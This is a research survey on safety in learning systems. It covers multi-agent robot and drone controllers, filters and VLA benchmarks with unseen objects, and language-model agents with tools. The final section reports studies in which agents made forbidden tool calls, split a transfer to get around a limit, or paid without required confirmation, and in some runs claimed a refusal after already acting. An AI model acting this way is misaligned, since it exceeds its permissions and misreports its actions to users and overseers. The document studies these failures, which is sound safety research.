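| Task | Goal-seeking controller alone | With safety controller | With learned planner as well (HMM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (agents share out the goals) | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Target (each agent has its own goal) | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
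| Bicycle (own goals, car-like steering) | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drone (three dimensions) | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

Most of the safety comes from the safety controller. In the Bicycle task, the controller also reduced success, because it kept more agents from reaching their goals than it saved from collisions. The planner restored much of the lost progress in Spread, where agents can divide the goals among themselves, but it added only one percentage point in Target, where almost 28% of agents stayed safe without reaching their goals. The planner also improved safety. In Spread, it cut the share of unsafe agents from 2.4% to 0.2%, perhaps because it kept agents out of situations that the safety controller handles badly.

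Guo and colleagues prove that HMM keeps a team of any size safe under certain assumptions. Every agent must start in a safe state, control only its own motion and know the positions and velocities of its neighbours. The constraints must be smooth and the same for both members of a pair, and some action within the agent's physical limits must satisfy them. Constraints that are at their limit at the same moment must be independent of one another, and in the plane at most two can be. The theorem therefore excludes cases like the robot caught between two neighbours on the track.

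In practice, fewer than 2% of agents violated a constraint during training. Guo and colleagues identify four causes:

- The controller acts in discrete time steps, while the proof assumes continuous time.
- Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles, and a newly included one may already be too close.
- When too many constraints are at their limit, the controller finds a compromise that may not satisfy them exactly.
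- Agents have to estimate their neighbours' states, and the estimates contain errors.

The second and third causes should become more common in denser scenes. They evidently remained rare with 21 agents on these maps, but the results don't show at what density they would stop being rare.

### Robots that run out of time

*Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also combines a hand-written safety check with learned coordination. The wheeled robots exchange information only within a limited range, so the links between them change as they move. Each robot scans the area ahead with 36 lidar beams. Before acting, it predicts its next position and checks that a safety disc around that position fits inside the area the lidar shows to be clear. If the disc doesn't fit, the robot searches for a safe turn, either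 at its planned speed or at 80% of it.

The team ran 100 simulated trials for each setting. A trial succeeded only if every robot reached its target in time without a collision. No trial ended in a collision at any team size, so every failure was a time-out:

| Number of robots | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 88% | 84% | 78% | 68% |
| Trials that ran out of time | 12% | 16% | 22% | 32% |

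Zero collisions in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). The hand-written check was responsible for the low rate. In a separate test, removing it raised the share of trials with a collision from zero to 31–45%, depending on how close the robots had to get to their targets.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the time-outs to congestion. The first robots to arrive stop near the targets and block the others, which have to wait or wander outside. Part of the decline, however, occurs because a run counts as a success only if every robot arrives in time, which is harder with more robots. If each robot had the same independent chance of arriving in time, a success rate of 88% with five robots would imply 82% with eight. The actual rate was 68%, so crowding also made each robot less likely to arrive in time. On the same assumption, a robot's chance of being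 late almost doubled, from 2.5% to 4.7%.

### Racing drones and the value of varied opponents

Other systems have no safety filter and learn to avoid collisions because they lose reward for them. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives a small example. Action A has a task value of 10 and a safety value of −5, while action B has 9 and −1. The agent multiplies the safety value by a weight λ, adds the task value, and picks the action with the higher total. It chooses the riskier action A whenever λ is below 0.25, so the weight discourages risky actions without ruling them out. Larger teams also have more pairs that can collide. If the risk per pair stayed the same, ten agents (45 pairs) would have 15 times as many collisions as three agents (3 pairs).

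Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used penalties to train drones that race through seven gates at up to 22 m/s. A drone earns reward for progress and rank, and loses reward for coming within 20 cm of an opponent or for crashing. Training races for the multi-agent methods had four drones, so each learner faced three opponents. The methods differed mainly in who those opponents were:

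| Opponents in training | Result when four copies of a policy race each other |
|---|---|
| None | 85% probability of a collision at the first gate |
| Three others learning at the same time | About 60% of the race completed |
| Its own earlier versions (self-play) | About 90% completed |
| Its own earlier versions and 20 other policies (league play) | About 90% completed |

Race completion is the average share of the race that a drone flies before it crashes. Drones that had learned together almost never hit one another, because each had settled on a different line through the course. A drone racing against copies of itself could not rely on this, because it had learned to avoid particular partners, which is the multi-agent equivalent of a grounded constraint.

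League play drew opponents from the learner's own past 75% of the time and otherwise from a fixed pool. That pool contained four policies trained alone, which ignored other drones, and sixteen taken from different stages of joint training. With four drones, race completion was about the same under league play as under self-play. With more drones than training had included, league play did better, although the opponents in these tests were still copies of the same policy. Geles and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice against reckless opponents and unfamiliar racing lines.

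League play did not make the policy safe with eight drones. Completion fell gradually as drones were added, reaching 56% with eight. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the crash rate was 23.30%, compared with 77.99% for drones trained alone. The larger races were also more crowded, because all the drones started 1 m apart and headed for the same 1.5 m wide gate. In real races without a human pilot, every drone finished in races with two or three drones, and average completion was 91% with four.

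The results also depended on how the network combined information about its opponents. Geles and colleagues replaced the attention step with a fixed list of opponents, padded with zeros. This version crashed into gates more often than into other drones, so the poor representation of opponents had disrupted its flying in general.

### How the three designs fail

As density rises, the three designs tend to fail in different ways:

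| Design | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with learned coordination | Stays high while some action satisfies the rule | Agents wait, block one another or run out of time |
| Learned certificate (a barrier function) | Falls when neighbourhoods differ from those in training | Falls when agents deadlock |
| Learned penalty | Falls as encounters become more frequent | Agents keep moving, and collisions end their progress |

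A fixed formula calculates the stopping distance to the twentieth neighbour in the same way as to the first, so its results remain valid as long as the measurements are correct. Its failures are mostly in enforcing the constraints and keeping the agents moving. A learned certificate can also be wrong about an unfamiliar arrangement of neighbours. A learned penalty influences behaviour only through training, and nothing checks the chosen action during use.

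The studies measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. A 68% success rate for whole teams may reflect better performance than an 80% success rate for individual agents. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is the most informative because all three designs faced the same tasks. But it favours the fixed rule, because the tests counted collisions and the rule is a formula for avoiding them.

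### Constraints without a formula

Many constraints are harder to write down than distance. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists contact force, energy and friction among the quantities a robot may have to keep within limits when it touches things. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their controller is poorly suited to such tasks. For liquids and soft objects, engineers often can't derive how a motion will affect the constraint. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, concludes that learned filters are indispensable for tasks like these, even without strict guarantees.

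*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested two learned, camera-based filters on a real robot arm that had to lift a bag without spilling its contents. The first was designed to interfere as little as possible. It prevented spills but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. The second adjusted the arm's motion more smoothly, and 80% of its trials were both safe and successful, compared with 38% for the first. A learned constraint can therefore hinder progress even with a single object, and how a filter intervenes can matter as much as what it has learned.

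A robot that carries such a bag through a crowded kitchen would need a distance rule for people as well as a learned filter for spills. It may have to brake hard to avoid a person but gently to avoid a spill. Each constraint would then permit some motions, but no motion might satisfy both.

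## Unseen kinds of object in robot manipulation

A kitchen robot will also meet unfamiliar objects. The cup rule clearly applies to another laptop placed on the counter, but with a hearing aid, the system first has to decide whether the rule applies.

An object can be new in its shape, its category or the danger it poses:

| What is new | Example for the cup rule | What the system has to work out |
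|---|---|---|
| Shape | A laptop folded back on itself like a tent | Where the object begins and ends |
| Category | A hearing aid, when training showed only laptops and phones | Whether the rule covers the object |
| Hazard | A pan of hot oil, which spatters violently if water falls into it | That the robot needs another rule |

A depth camera may be enough to handle a new shape, but a system can recognize every object perfectly and still lack a rule for a new hazard. For example, if its only rule is about electronics, that rule doesn't cover the pan and the oil, even when the system labels both correctly.

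Whether an object counts as new also depends on the stage of training. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm motions. Developers pretrain them on huge collections of images, text and robot recordings, then fine-tune them on a smaller set of demonstrations. In the experiments below, "unseen" means absent from the fine-tuning or from the training of the safety component, but the pretraining data may well have included similar objects.

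### Obstacles of unfamiliar shape

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-Safety*, a simulated benchmark of 75 tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from the two easier levels of four groups. The hardest level and the whole fifth group, which concerns dangerous instructions, appeared only in the tests.

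Two of the groups require the arm to avoid something. In one, obstacles stand on the table. In the other, a human hand holds an object in the arm's way. At the easiest level the obstacles are familiar and stationary, and at the middle level they move. At the hardest level, the table holds stationary obstacles of unfamiliar shape, and the hand holds unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar poses. A violation ends the episode, so an episode succeeds only if the arm completes the task without one. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of the six models that succeeded often enough to compare:

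| Model | Table: familiar | Table: moving | Table: new shape | Hand: familiar | Hand: moving | Hand: new object and pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| π0.5 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | 52.7 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 44.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
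| UniVLA | 38.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 19.3 |

New shapes on the table lowered the scores of five of the six models by only about one to five percentage points, and new hand-held objects lowered them by at most four. The sixth model, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 25 points with new shapes and 19 with new hand-held objects. It had the best scores with familiar obstacles, so a developer who chose a model on those scores would have picked the one whose scores fell most with new objects.

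A success rate does not show whether the failed episodes were dangerous. With unfamiliar hand-held objects, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 11.7%. In another 39% and 46% of episodes, respectively, the arm neither collided nor finished. A conventional motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of episodes and never collided, so most scenes had a safe route. Most of the collision-free failures were therefore losses of progress. Cui and colleagues saw arms that stopped too early, wavered until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object.

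In the easiest table tasks, swapping in unseen objects alone raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, a difference of no more than a couple of episodes. Rearranging the objects alone raised it to 6.3%, so an unfamiliar arrangement was at least as much of a problem for this model as an unfamiliar object.

The ability to avoid obstacles came from demonstrations that included them. π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes without fine-tuning, and still collided in 60.3% after fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles. More demonstrations with familiar objects also helped with unfamiliar ones. When Cui and colleagues increased the number per task from 50 to 500, collisions with the new hand-held objects fell from 12.7% to 10.0% for π0.5 and from 20.0% to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT.

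Transfer was much worse when the arm had to grasp the unfamiliar object. At the hardest level of the grasping tasks, objects appear in orientations absent from training. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 78.7% at the easiest level to 35.3% at the hardest, and that of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 50.0% to 1.3%. The arm can avoid an obstacle with only a rough estimate of the space it occupies, but to pick up an object it has to find a suitable place to grip. A rule such as "keep clear of everything on the table" should therefore transfer to new shapes more easily than "hold knives by the handle".

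### A safety filter with a written constraint

In these avoidance tasks, the robot could treat everything in its path as an obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues' filter has to protect only the objects named in an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle". The instruction can change from task to task without retraining the filter.

The main part of the filter is a critic, a network that estimates Q(z, a), the smallest future safety margin if the arm takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. The input z combines the camera images, the robot's position and the sentence. The margin h is, as before, the smallest distance to a named object minus a threshold.

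The method comes from reachability analysis, which asks from which states a system can still avoid a forbidden region. If V(s) is the best achievable worst-case margin from state s, then

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst margin is either the present one or the worst still to come under the best choice of action. If V(s) is negative, no action can prevent a violation, even if the arm is still clear of the object.

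The critic learns V from simulated steps. For each step, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min{ h(s), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) },

where a′ is the next action and the discount γ sets how much the future counts. Suppose the arm is 6 cm outside the threshold, but the proposed action would make it so fast that even the best evasive move would end 1 cm inside. With γ = 0.99 the target is 0.01 × 6 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.93 cm, so the critic learns to reject the action. With γ = 0.5 the target would be 2.5 cm, and the critic would learn to accept it.

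During use, the filter lets an action through if its estimated value is above a small positive margin. Otherwise it generates up to 200 alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. This takes about 0.22 seconds per step, but the robot's control loop allows only 0.05 seconds. The simulator waits for the filter, but a real robot would need a faster method. Tabbara and colleagues found that using a learned safe action directly takes 0.043 seconds and is often about as safe.

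#### The test with unseen objects

Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter with a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book. They then tested it with a moka pot, a white box and a yellow book. Each scene contained two objects, and the sentence named only one. In one run, the controller steered the arm towards the named object, and the filter should have prevented contact. In the other, it steered towards the unnamed object, and the filter should have allowed contact. In Safe Grab the arm moves a block, and in Safe Wipe it wipes a table:

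| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Safe Grab, unseen | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Safe Wipe, familiar | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Safe Wipe, unseen | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

The last column shows how well the filter told the two objects apart, an ability it almost lost in Safe Grab. The arm hit the forbidden object twice as often as before and was also less likely to reach the permitted one. Most likely, the critic could no longer connect the words with the right object, which is a judgement failure, because a filter that had only become too cautious or too lenient would have moved both rates in the same direction.

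In Safe Wipe both rates rose by similar amounts, so the filter mainly intervened less. It was already poor at telling familiar objects apart. If these tests used 50 scenes each, like the main experiment, the increase in Safe Grab is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the increase in Safe Wipe could be. Some of the new objects were also similar to familiar ones. A yellow book differs from a black one mainly in colour, while the moka pot belongs to a different category.

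The critic's input may be part of the problem, because the filter averages 968 lists of image and text features into one, which can dilute the signal from a small object. Tabbara and colleagues replaced the averaging with a learned attention step and tested it on familiar objects. In Safe Grab, contact with permitted objects rose from 74% to 84% and collisions did not increase, but in Safe Wipe collisions rose from 38% to 64%. Storing the unaveraged features for training would also take about 740 GB instead of 0.8 GB.

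#### Wrong words and matching colours

In a third task, the arm stacked coloured blocks in a given order, guided by sentences such as "grasp the red cube". The controller always reached for the nearest block, which was always the wrong one at the start, so the filter had to redirect it. With three blocks, the arm followed the correct order in 80% of episodes with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, the rate was 64% with familiar colours and 44% with new ones.

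Tabbara and colleagues then changed the two loose blocks in the three-block version to find out which features the filter relied on:

| Loose blocks | Sentence | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes in new colours | Correct | 82% |
| Two cylinders in new colours | Correct | 72% |
| Two cylinders in new colours | Says "cube" instead of "cylinder" | 64% |
| A cylinder and a cube of the same colour | Correct | 62% |

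Only the colour could identify the block when the sentence named the wrong shape, and only the shape could when both blocks had the same colour. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter uses both colour and shape. However, a filter that redirected the arm to one of the two loose blocks at random would be right about half the time, so 62% and 64% are weak evidence, while the 82% for new colours is much stronger.

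If someone tells a robot to avoid "the glass jug" and the only jug is plastic, the filter could protect the plastic jug, ignore the constraint, or stop and ask. Using the closest match is usually the cautious choice when the robot has to avoid an object, but when it has to grasp one, this could lead it to pick up the wrong thing.

Even with familiar objects, the filter handles only the types of constraint it was trained on, such as avoiding a named object or approaching one. A new sentence can therefore apply a known type of rule to a new object, but it can't add a new type, such as a limit on how far a cup may tilt.

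### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

Many robots have no separate filter, so their safety depends on the policy. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on 200 simulated household tasks, each with a safety rule that is separate from the goal. For example, a jar must stay on the table until its lid is closed. A program checks the exact state of the simulation against the rule at every step and records the first violation without stopping the robot.

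Each task also has four altered versions, which change the target object, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects or the room. The altered target has a bright new colour but the same shape, weight and friction, so it tests an unfamiliar appearance, not an unfamiliar category. The new colour and the new room reduced the fine-tuned π0.5's rate of safe completion more than the new wording or positions did, although an object's colour has no bearing on whether the robot may knock it over. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned behaviour tied to the look of the scene instead of a response to the constraint.

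They compare safe completions because, as in Safety Gymnasium, the violation rate alone can mislead. Three VLAs without fine-tuning on these tasks avoided violations in 78–83% of runs, which sounds respectable. But they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and between half and four-fifths of their violation-free runs were ones in which the arm never touched a relevant object. In the runs where it did, 30–54% ended with a violation. Multiplying two rates gives the overall figure:

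violation rate = share of runs with contact × share of those runs with a violation.

For π0.5, fine-tuning changed both factors:

| π0.5 | Runs with contact | Violations among those runs | Violations among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| After fine-tuning | 84% | 21% | 18% |

The last column shows only a slight improvement, although the policy had become much safer whenever it touched anything. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, violations became less common among runs with contact, but the overall violation rate more than doubled, from 16.8% to 37.3%, because the model touched objects more often.

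Unfamiliar objects make it especially easy to mistake failure for safety. A policy that doesn't recognise the target may never reach it, which lowers the violation rate only because the policy has stopped working. A test with new objects should report how often the robot engaged with them. It should also count safe and unsafe successes separately, because the fine-tuned policies broke the rule in between 6% and 21% of their successful runs.

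Peng and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a real arm, with 30 runs in each of twelve matched settings. Rates of safe completion in simulation were strongly correlated with those on the real arm (0.88), but violation rates were not (0.09). Simulation was therefore useful for ranking the policies, but not for estimating how often a real robot would break the rule.

### New hazards and familiar motions

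A robot can also recognise every object and move skilfully but still do something dangerous because it doesn't know that the combination is a hazard. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with pairs of scenes that call for almost the same motion, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot and inserting a metal utensil into a power strip.

They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. As training went on, the models completed more of both the safe and the hazardous tasks. By the end, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones in simulation. Its skill transferred to new objects, as developers usually want, but nothing in its training had taught it when not to use it.

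Completion rates understate the danger, because a robot may fail to finish a hazardous task through clumsiness. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached the point where harm was imminent. π0 did so in 61% of hazardous runs. In the power strip scene it reached that point in 80% of runs, compared with 78% in the harmless version, so there was no sign that it avoided the hazard.

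They then tested π0 on a real arm, with harmless stand-ins such as an unplugged power strip and a soft doll. They compared fine-tuning on safe tasks alone with a version that added refusals. In a refusal demonstration, the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to approach and then returns to its home position. The refusals made up half of the training data. Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials for each instruction:

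| Task | Safe tasks only: safe version completed | Safe tasks only: hazard completed | With refusals: safe version completed | With refusals: hazard completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting a utensil into a power strip | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
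| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

With refusals in the training data, the arm completed only two hazardous tasks in 500 trials (0.4%), and its average performance on safe tasks hardly changed. This is a large effect, but Chen and colleagues generated the refusals from the same pairs of scenarios that they used for evaluation, and they report no test on hazards left out of the training. The result therefore shows that a robot can learn to refuse a list of known hazards, but not that a robot that has learned to keep forks out of power strips would also keep water away from hot oil.

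The simulated results give some reason to doubt that learned refusals carry over to new kinds of object. After refusal training, the remaining hazards were concentrated in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned surface patterns. A policy that reacts to the sight of a socket might refuse a new hazard involving a socket but miss one among familiar kitchen objects. A fair test would leave a whole category of hazard out of training, for instance by training refusals on electrical and fire hazards and testing them on chemical ones.

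### Telling the policy the rule

Tabbara and colleagues tested the simpler approach of adding the constraint to the policy's instruction. They told π0.5 "do not hit or grasp any object", but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They suggest that its training data contained no such constraints.

Peng and colleagues included the rule in the instruction during fine-tuning as well as testing. Among π0.5's runs with contact, the share without violations rose from 61% to 74% in the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% in tasks with stacked objects. Two other models also improved on the jar tasks but had mixed results with the stacks. These results suggest that a written rule can influence a policy, but not reliably enough to extend a constraint to new objects.

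### Asking a vision-language model during use

Another approach is to use a vision-language model to identify hazardous objects or actions while the robot is working. The model's training text and images cover far more hazards than any set of robot demonstrations could. It may recognize that combining water and hot oil is dangerous even if no engineer has written that rule.

The model's answer can become a constraint for a separate safety filter. For example, Brunke and colleagues built an arm that uses a language model to determine which objects a full cup must not pass over. Tabbara and colleagues describe a similar system for mobile robots by Santos and colleagues (2025). A vision-language model updates a map of forbidden areas, and the software then recomputes the filter. The filter doesn't need the reason an area is forbidden, so it can treat a new hazard like any other obstacle.

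Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the model only decides whether the robot may proceed. The model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action. If it detects a hazard, the robot holds still. It had no training on the benchmark, so these results say more about unseen hazards than the refusal experiment does:

| Type of hazard | Hazardous tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
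|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The model missed every property hazard, such as throwing a ring in the bin. In one case, it described the act as harmless, so it had misjudged the consequences rather than misperceived the scene. By contrast, the robot with refusal training never discarded the valuables in its tests. Refusal training can cover hazards that a general model dismisses, as long as developers think of them, and a general model can cover some of the hazards they forget.

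The false alarms also matter, because a kitchen robot that stopped during a third of harmless tasks near a stove would be hard to use, and its owner might switch the check off.

#### How much depends on recognition

Many of the instructions in this test named the dangerous objects, as in "Place the phone onto the cooktop," so the model could often detect the hazard from the words alone. Across all the test scenes, it flagged 83% of hazardous tasks when it had both text and image, 92% with only the text, and 24% with only the image. The image-only condition is harsh because a picture doesn't show what the robot is about to do. Still, the text helped more than the image in detecting hazards, and the image mainly reduced false alarms, from 25% to 14%.

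A user would probably say "bring me the water" without mentioning a hearing aid in the robot's path. The model would have to find the hearing aid in the image, identify it and recognize that water from the cup could damage it. If the model found and identified 80% of such objects and then judged 90% of those correctly, it would protect 72% of them. Better knowledge of hazards alone could raise this to at most 80%.

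Cui and colleagues tested two models on dangerous instructions with different degrees of disguise. Each model saw an image of the scene and had to decide whether to refuse:

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 refused | RynnBrain-CoP refused |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Harmful because of basic physics | 40% | 72% |
| Harmful only because of subtle details of the situation | 20% | 36% |

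Both models did worst when the danger depended on the situation, as it does when an unfamiliar object lies in the robot's path.

Models also have trouble detecting violations in progress. The best of the eleven models that Tabbara and colleagues tested caught only 56.4% of violations, although the objects to avoid were all familiar. Another caught 85.6% but also raised a false alarm in 64% of harmless scenes. When the models were given short sequences of images, the best one caught only 37.6% of violations.

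Part of the reason is that the models often misidentify objects in the scene. The most accurate model correctly named the object in the gripper in 74% of images and the object closest to the gripper in 73%. Most of the others were right about half the time or less. If a model can't identify the object in the gripper, it can't determine whether the cup rule applies.

These results favour using a vision-language model to choose the constraints, and sensors and a geometric filter to handle distances, as Brunke and colleagues do. The models are better at identifying dangerous combinations than at detecting whether the arm is about to touch something. However, the filter can't protect an object that the model misses.

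The model, Qwen3-VL-32B, is also slow. It took about three seconds per answer, so Chen and colleagues queried it at the start of each task and then about every 20 control steps, using the latest answer in between. If someone puts a phone down in the robot's path, the arm may reach it before the next answer arrives. A fast filter can react to the phone as an obstacle, but it won't add the extra distance a full cup needs until the model answers.

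A cautious system could treat every object it can't identify as covered by the rule, provided it can tell when it is unsure. The cup would stay 10 cm away from the hearing aid, but also from an unfamiliar bowl or a ceramic tile. This would mean a small detour on a counter with a few unfamiliar objects, but if the counter were crowded with them, the cup might have no permitted route.

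## New tools, skills and peers for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or pay an invoice. Developers can later add tools, supply written instructions or connect the agent to other agents, and a safety rule the model has learned may not cover these additions.

### A tool is a kind of action

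A new tool gives a language-model agent another way to act, whereas a new object gives a robot another thing to act on. Each tool has a name, arguments (the inputs of each call) and effects on the world, so adding one increases the number of actions a learned rule must cover. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools by whether they only compute a result, read records, make changes the agent can correct later, or make changes nobody can undo. Sending an email belongs to the last group because the recipients may already have read it.

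Take the rule "never send customer data outside the company". As a lifted constraint it reads:

*For every tool t and every call of t: if the call reveals customer data, everyone who receives the data works for the company.*

Suppose an agent has practised this rule with an email tool, and the developers then add translate(text), which passes the text to an outside service. The call has no recipient to check, so if the agent has learned only to check email addresses, it will leak a customer's complaint by translating it. The lifted rule forbids this, but the narrower rule "never email customer data to an outside address" fits the agent's training equally well.

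An agent that uses the lifted action models of Juba and colleagues may not take a new type of action until recordings show how it works, but a language model can call a new tool as soon as it has read the tool's description.

Tools also combine, so an agent with 18 tools can make 324 ordered pairs of calls, and a nineteenth adds 37 more. For example, the agent may save a customer list in an internal folder, which the rule allows, and later use a new tool to give a supplier access to that folder. The second call contains no customer data, so the agent has to remember what the folder holds. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a study of research agents, notes this combinatorial growth and reports that an agent rewarded only for correct answers and formatting tended to overuse tools once it had more of them.

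### From refusing in words to refusing in actions

Most safety training and testing concerns text. A model learns to decline harmful requests in words, and developers hope it will also decline to carry them out.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals. In most of the 17,420 runs, a user pressed the agent for something it was not allowed to provide. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions and separately checked whether the model's final message was a refusal. All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. Even when the instructions told the model to verify that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with forbidden requests. The wording of the instructions changed the share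 of runs without forbidden calls by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive.

These runs look like enforcement failures, because the refusal shows that the model can judge the request correctly. But the program scored only the last message, so the model may not have recognised the problem until after it made the call.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the requests and rules the same and changed whether the model could act. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handled bank transfers with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger sums. Both models received 250 requests under three conditions: without tools, with tools that blocked violations, and with tools that allowed them. This makes 1,500 runs. Without tools, a violation meant advice that broke the rules.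 With tools, it meant an attempted or completed forbidden transfer:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1: text only → with tools | Mistral 7B: text only → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% → 63% | 0% → 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 0% → 85% | 0% → 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 0% → 82% | 18% → 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% → 44% | 2% → 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% → 12% | 18% → 18% |

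Yu and colleagues describe both models as perfectly compliant in text, but their detailed results support this only for Llama 3.1. Tool access had a large effect in most cases but none in two of Mistral's five categories. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but sent two payments of $1,000 when given a transfer tool.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five models using matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It seemed safe mainly because it rarely acted, like the robot policies that never touched anything.

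They also found a pattern of activity inside each model associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its text-only level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool at all.

Yu et al. and Gupta et al. compare models with and without tools, while Cartagena and Teixeira compare what a model says with the tool calls it makes in the same run. The results show that a refusal in text does not guarantee safe action. None of these experiments adds a new tool to a familiar set, so they don't show how well a rule practised with 18 tools carries over to a nineteenth.

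However, training on text can sometimes make a model's actions safer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training included no tool calls. The test used 296 other harmful requests, each with a web page that the model could fetch. After training, three models fetched the page for fewer harmful requests, with drops of 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four models lost some or all of their normal tool use or produced garbled calls. Each model was trained only once. The tool could only read pages, so the result may not apply to tools that send messages or move money.

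### Practising a rule with some tools and using it with others

Few experiments keep whole tools out of safety training, and the clearest is by Kovalenko and Redchych. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on recordings of office tasks with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and to-do lists. In these recordings, the agent proposed each irreversible action and waited for the user to confirm it. They tested the model in a simulated online shop with 17 tools that shared no names or arguments with the office tools. Paying, cancelling an order and requesting a refund were irreversible. The instructions in both settings told the model to confirm before any irreversible action.

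In 498 office tasks, the number of irreversible calls made without confirmation fell from 94 to zero after fine-tuning. In 547 shop tasks, it rose from 7 to 37, or to 24 with a cleaned version of the training data. The overall success rate in the shop tasks also rose, from 74% to 79% and 83%, so an average score would have hidden the problem. When the task was to buy an item, the fine-tuned models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks.

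Before fine-tuning, the model usually asked before spending money. Training seems to have replaced this broad habit with one tied to the names of the office tools. The tool descriptions did not include the effect labels, so the model had little besides the names to learn from. A second rule, to read current data before changing it, also failed to carry over. Success at changing a delivery address fell from 88% to between 38% and 45% because the models did not read the order first.

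Kovalenko and Redchych then added the effect labels to the descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office recordings. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance, but the share of purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. A label also has to describe the property that the rule is about. The label "read-only" would be correct for the translation tool, which changes nothing in the company's records, but it would not reveal the leak.

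Other changes to the training had side effects. A model trained to decline when none of its tools suited the request learned to do so, but it made 64 unconfirmed calls in the shop. Another model, trained on pairs of good and bad actions, made only 5 unconfirmed calls, but it completed 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a model that had the same amount of extra training without the bad examples.

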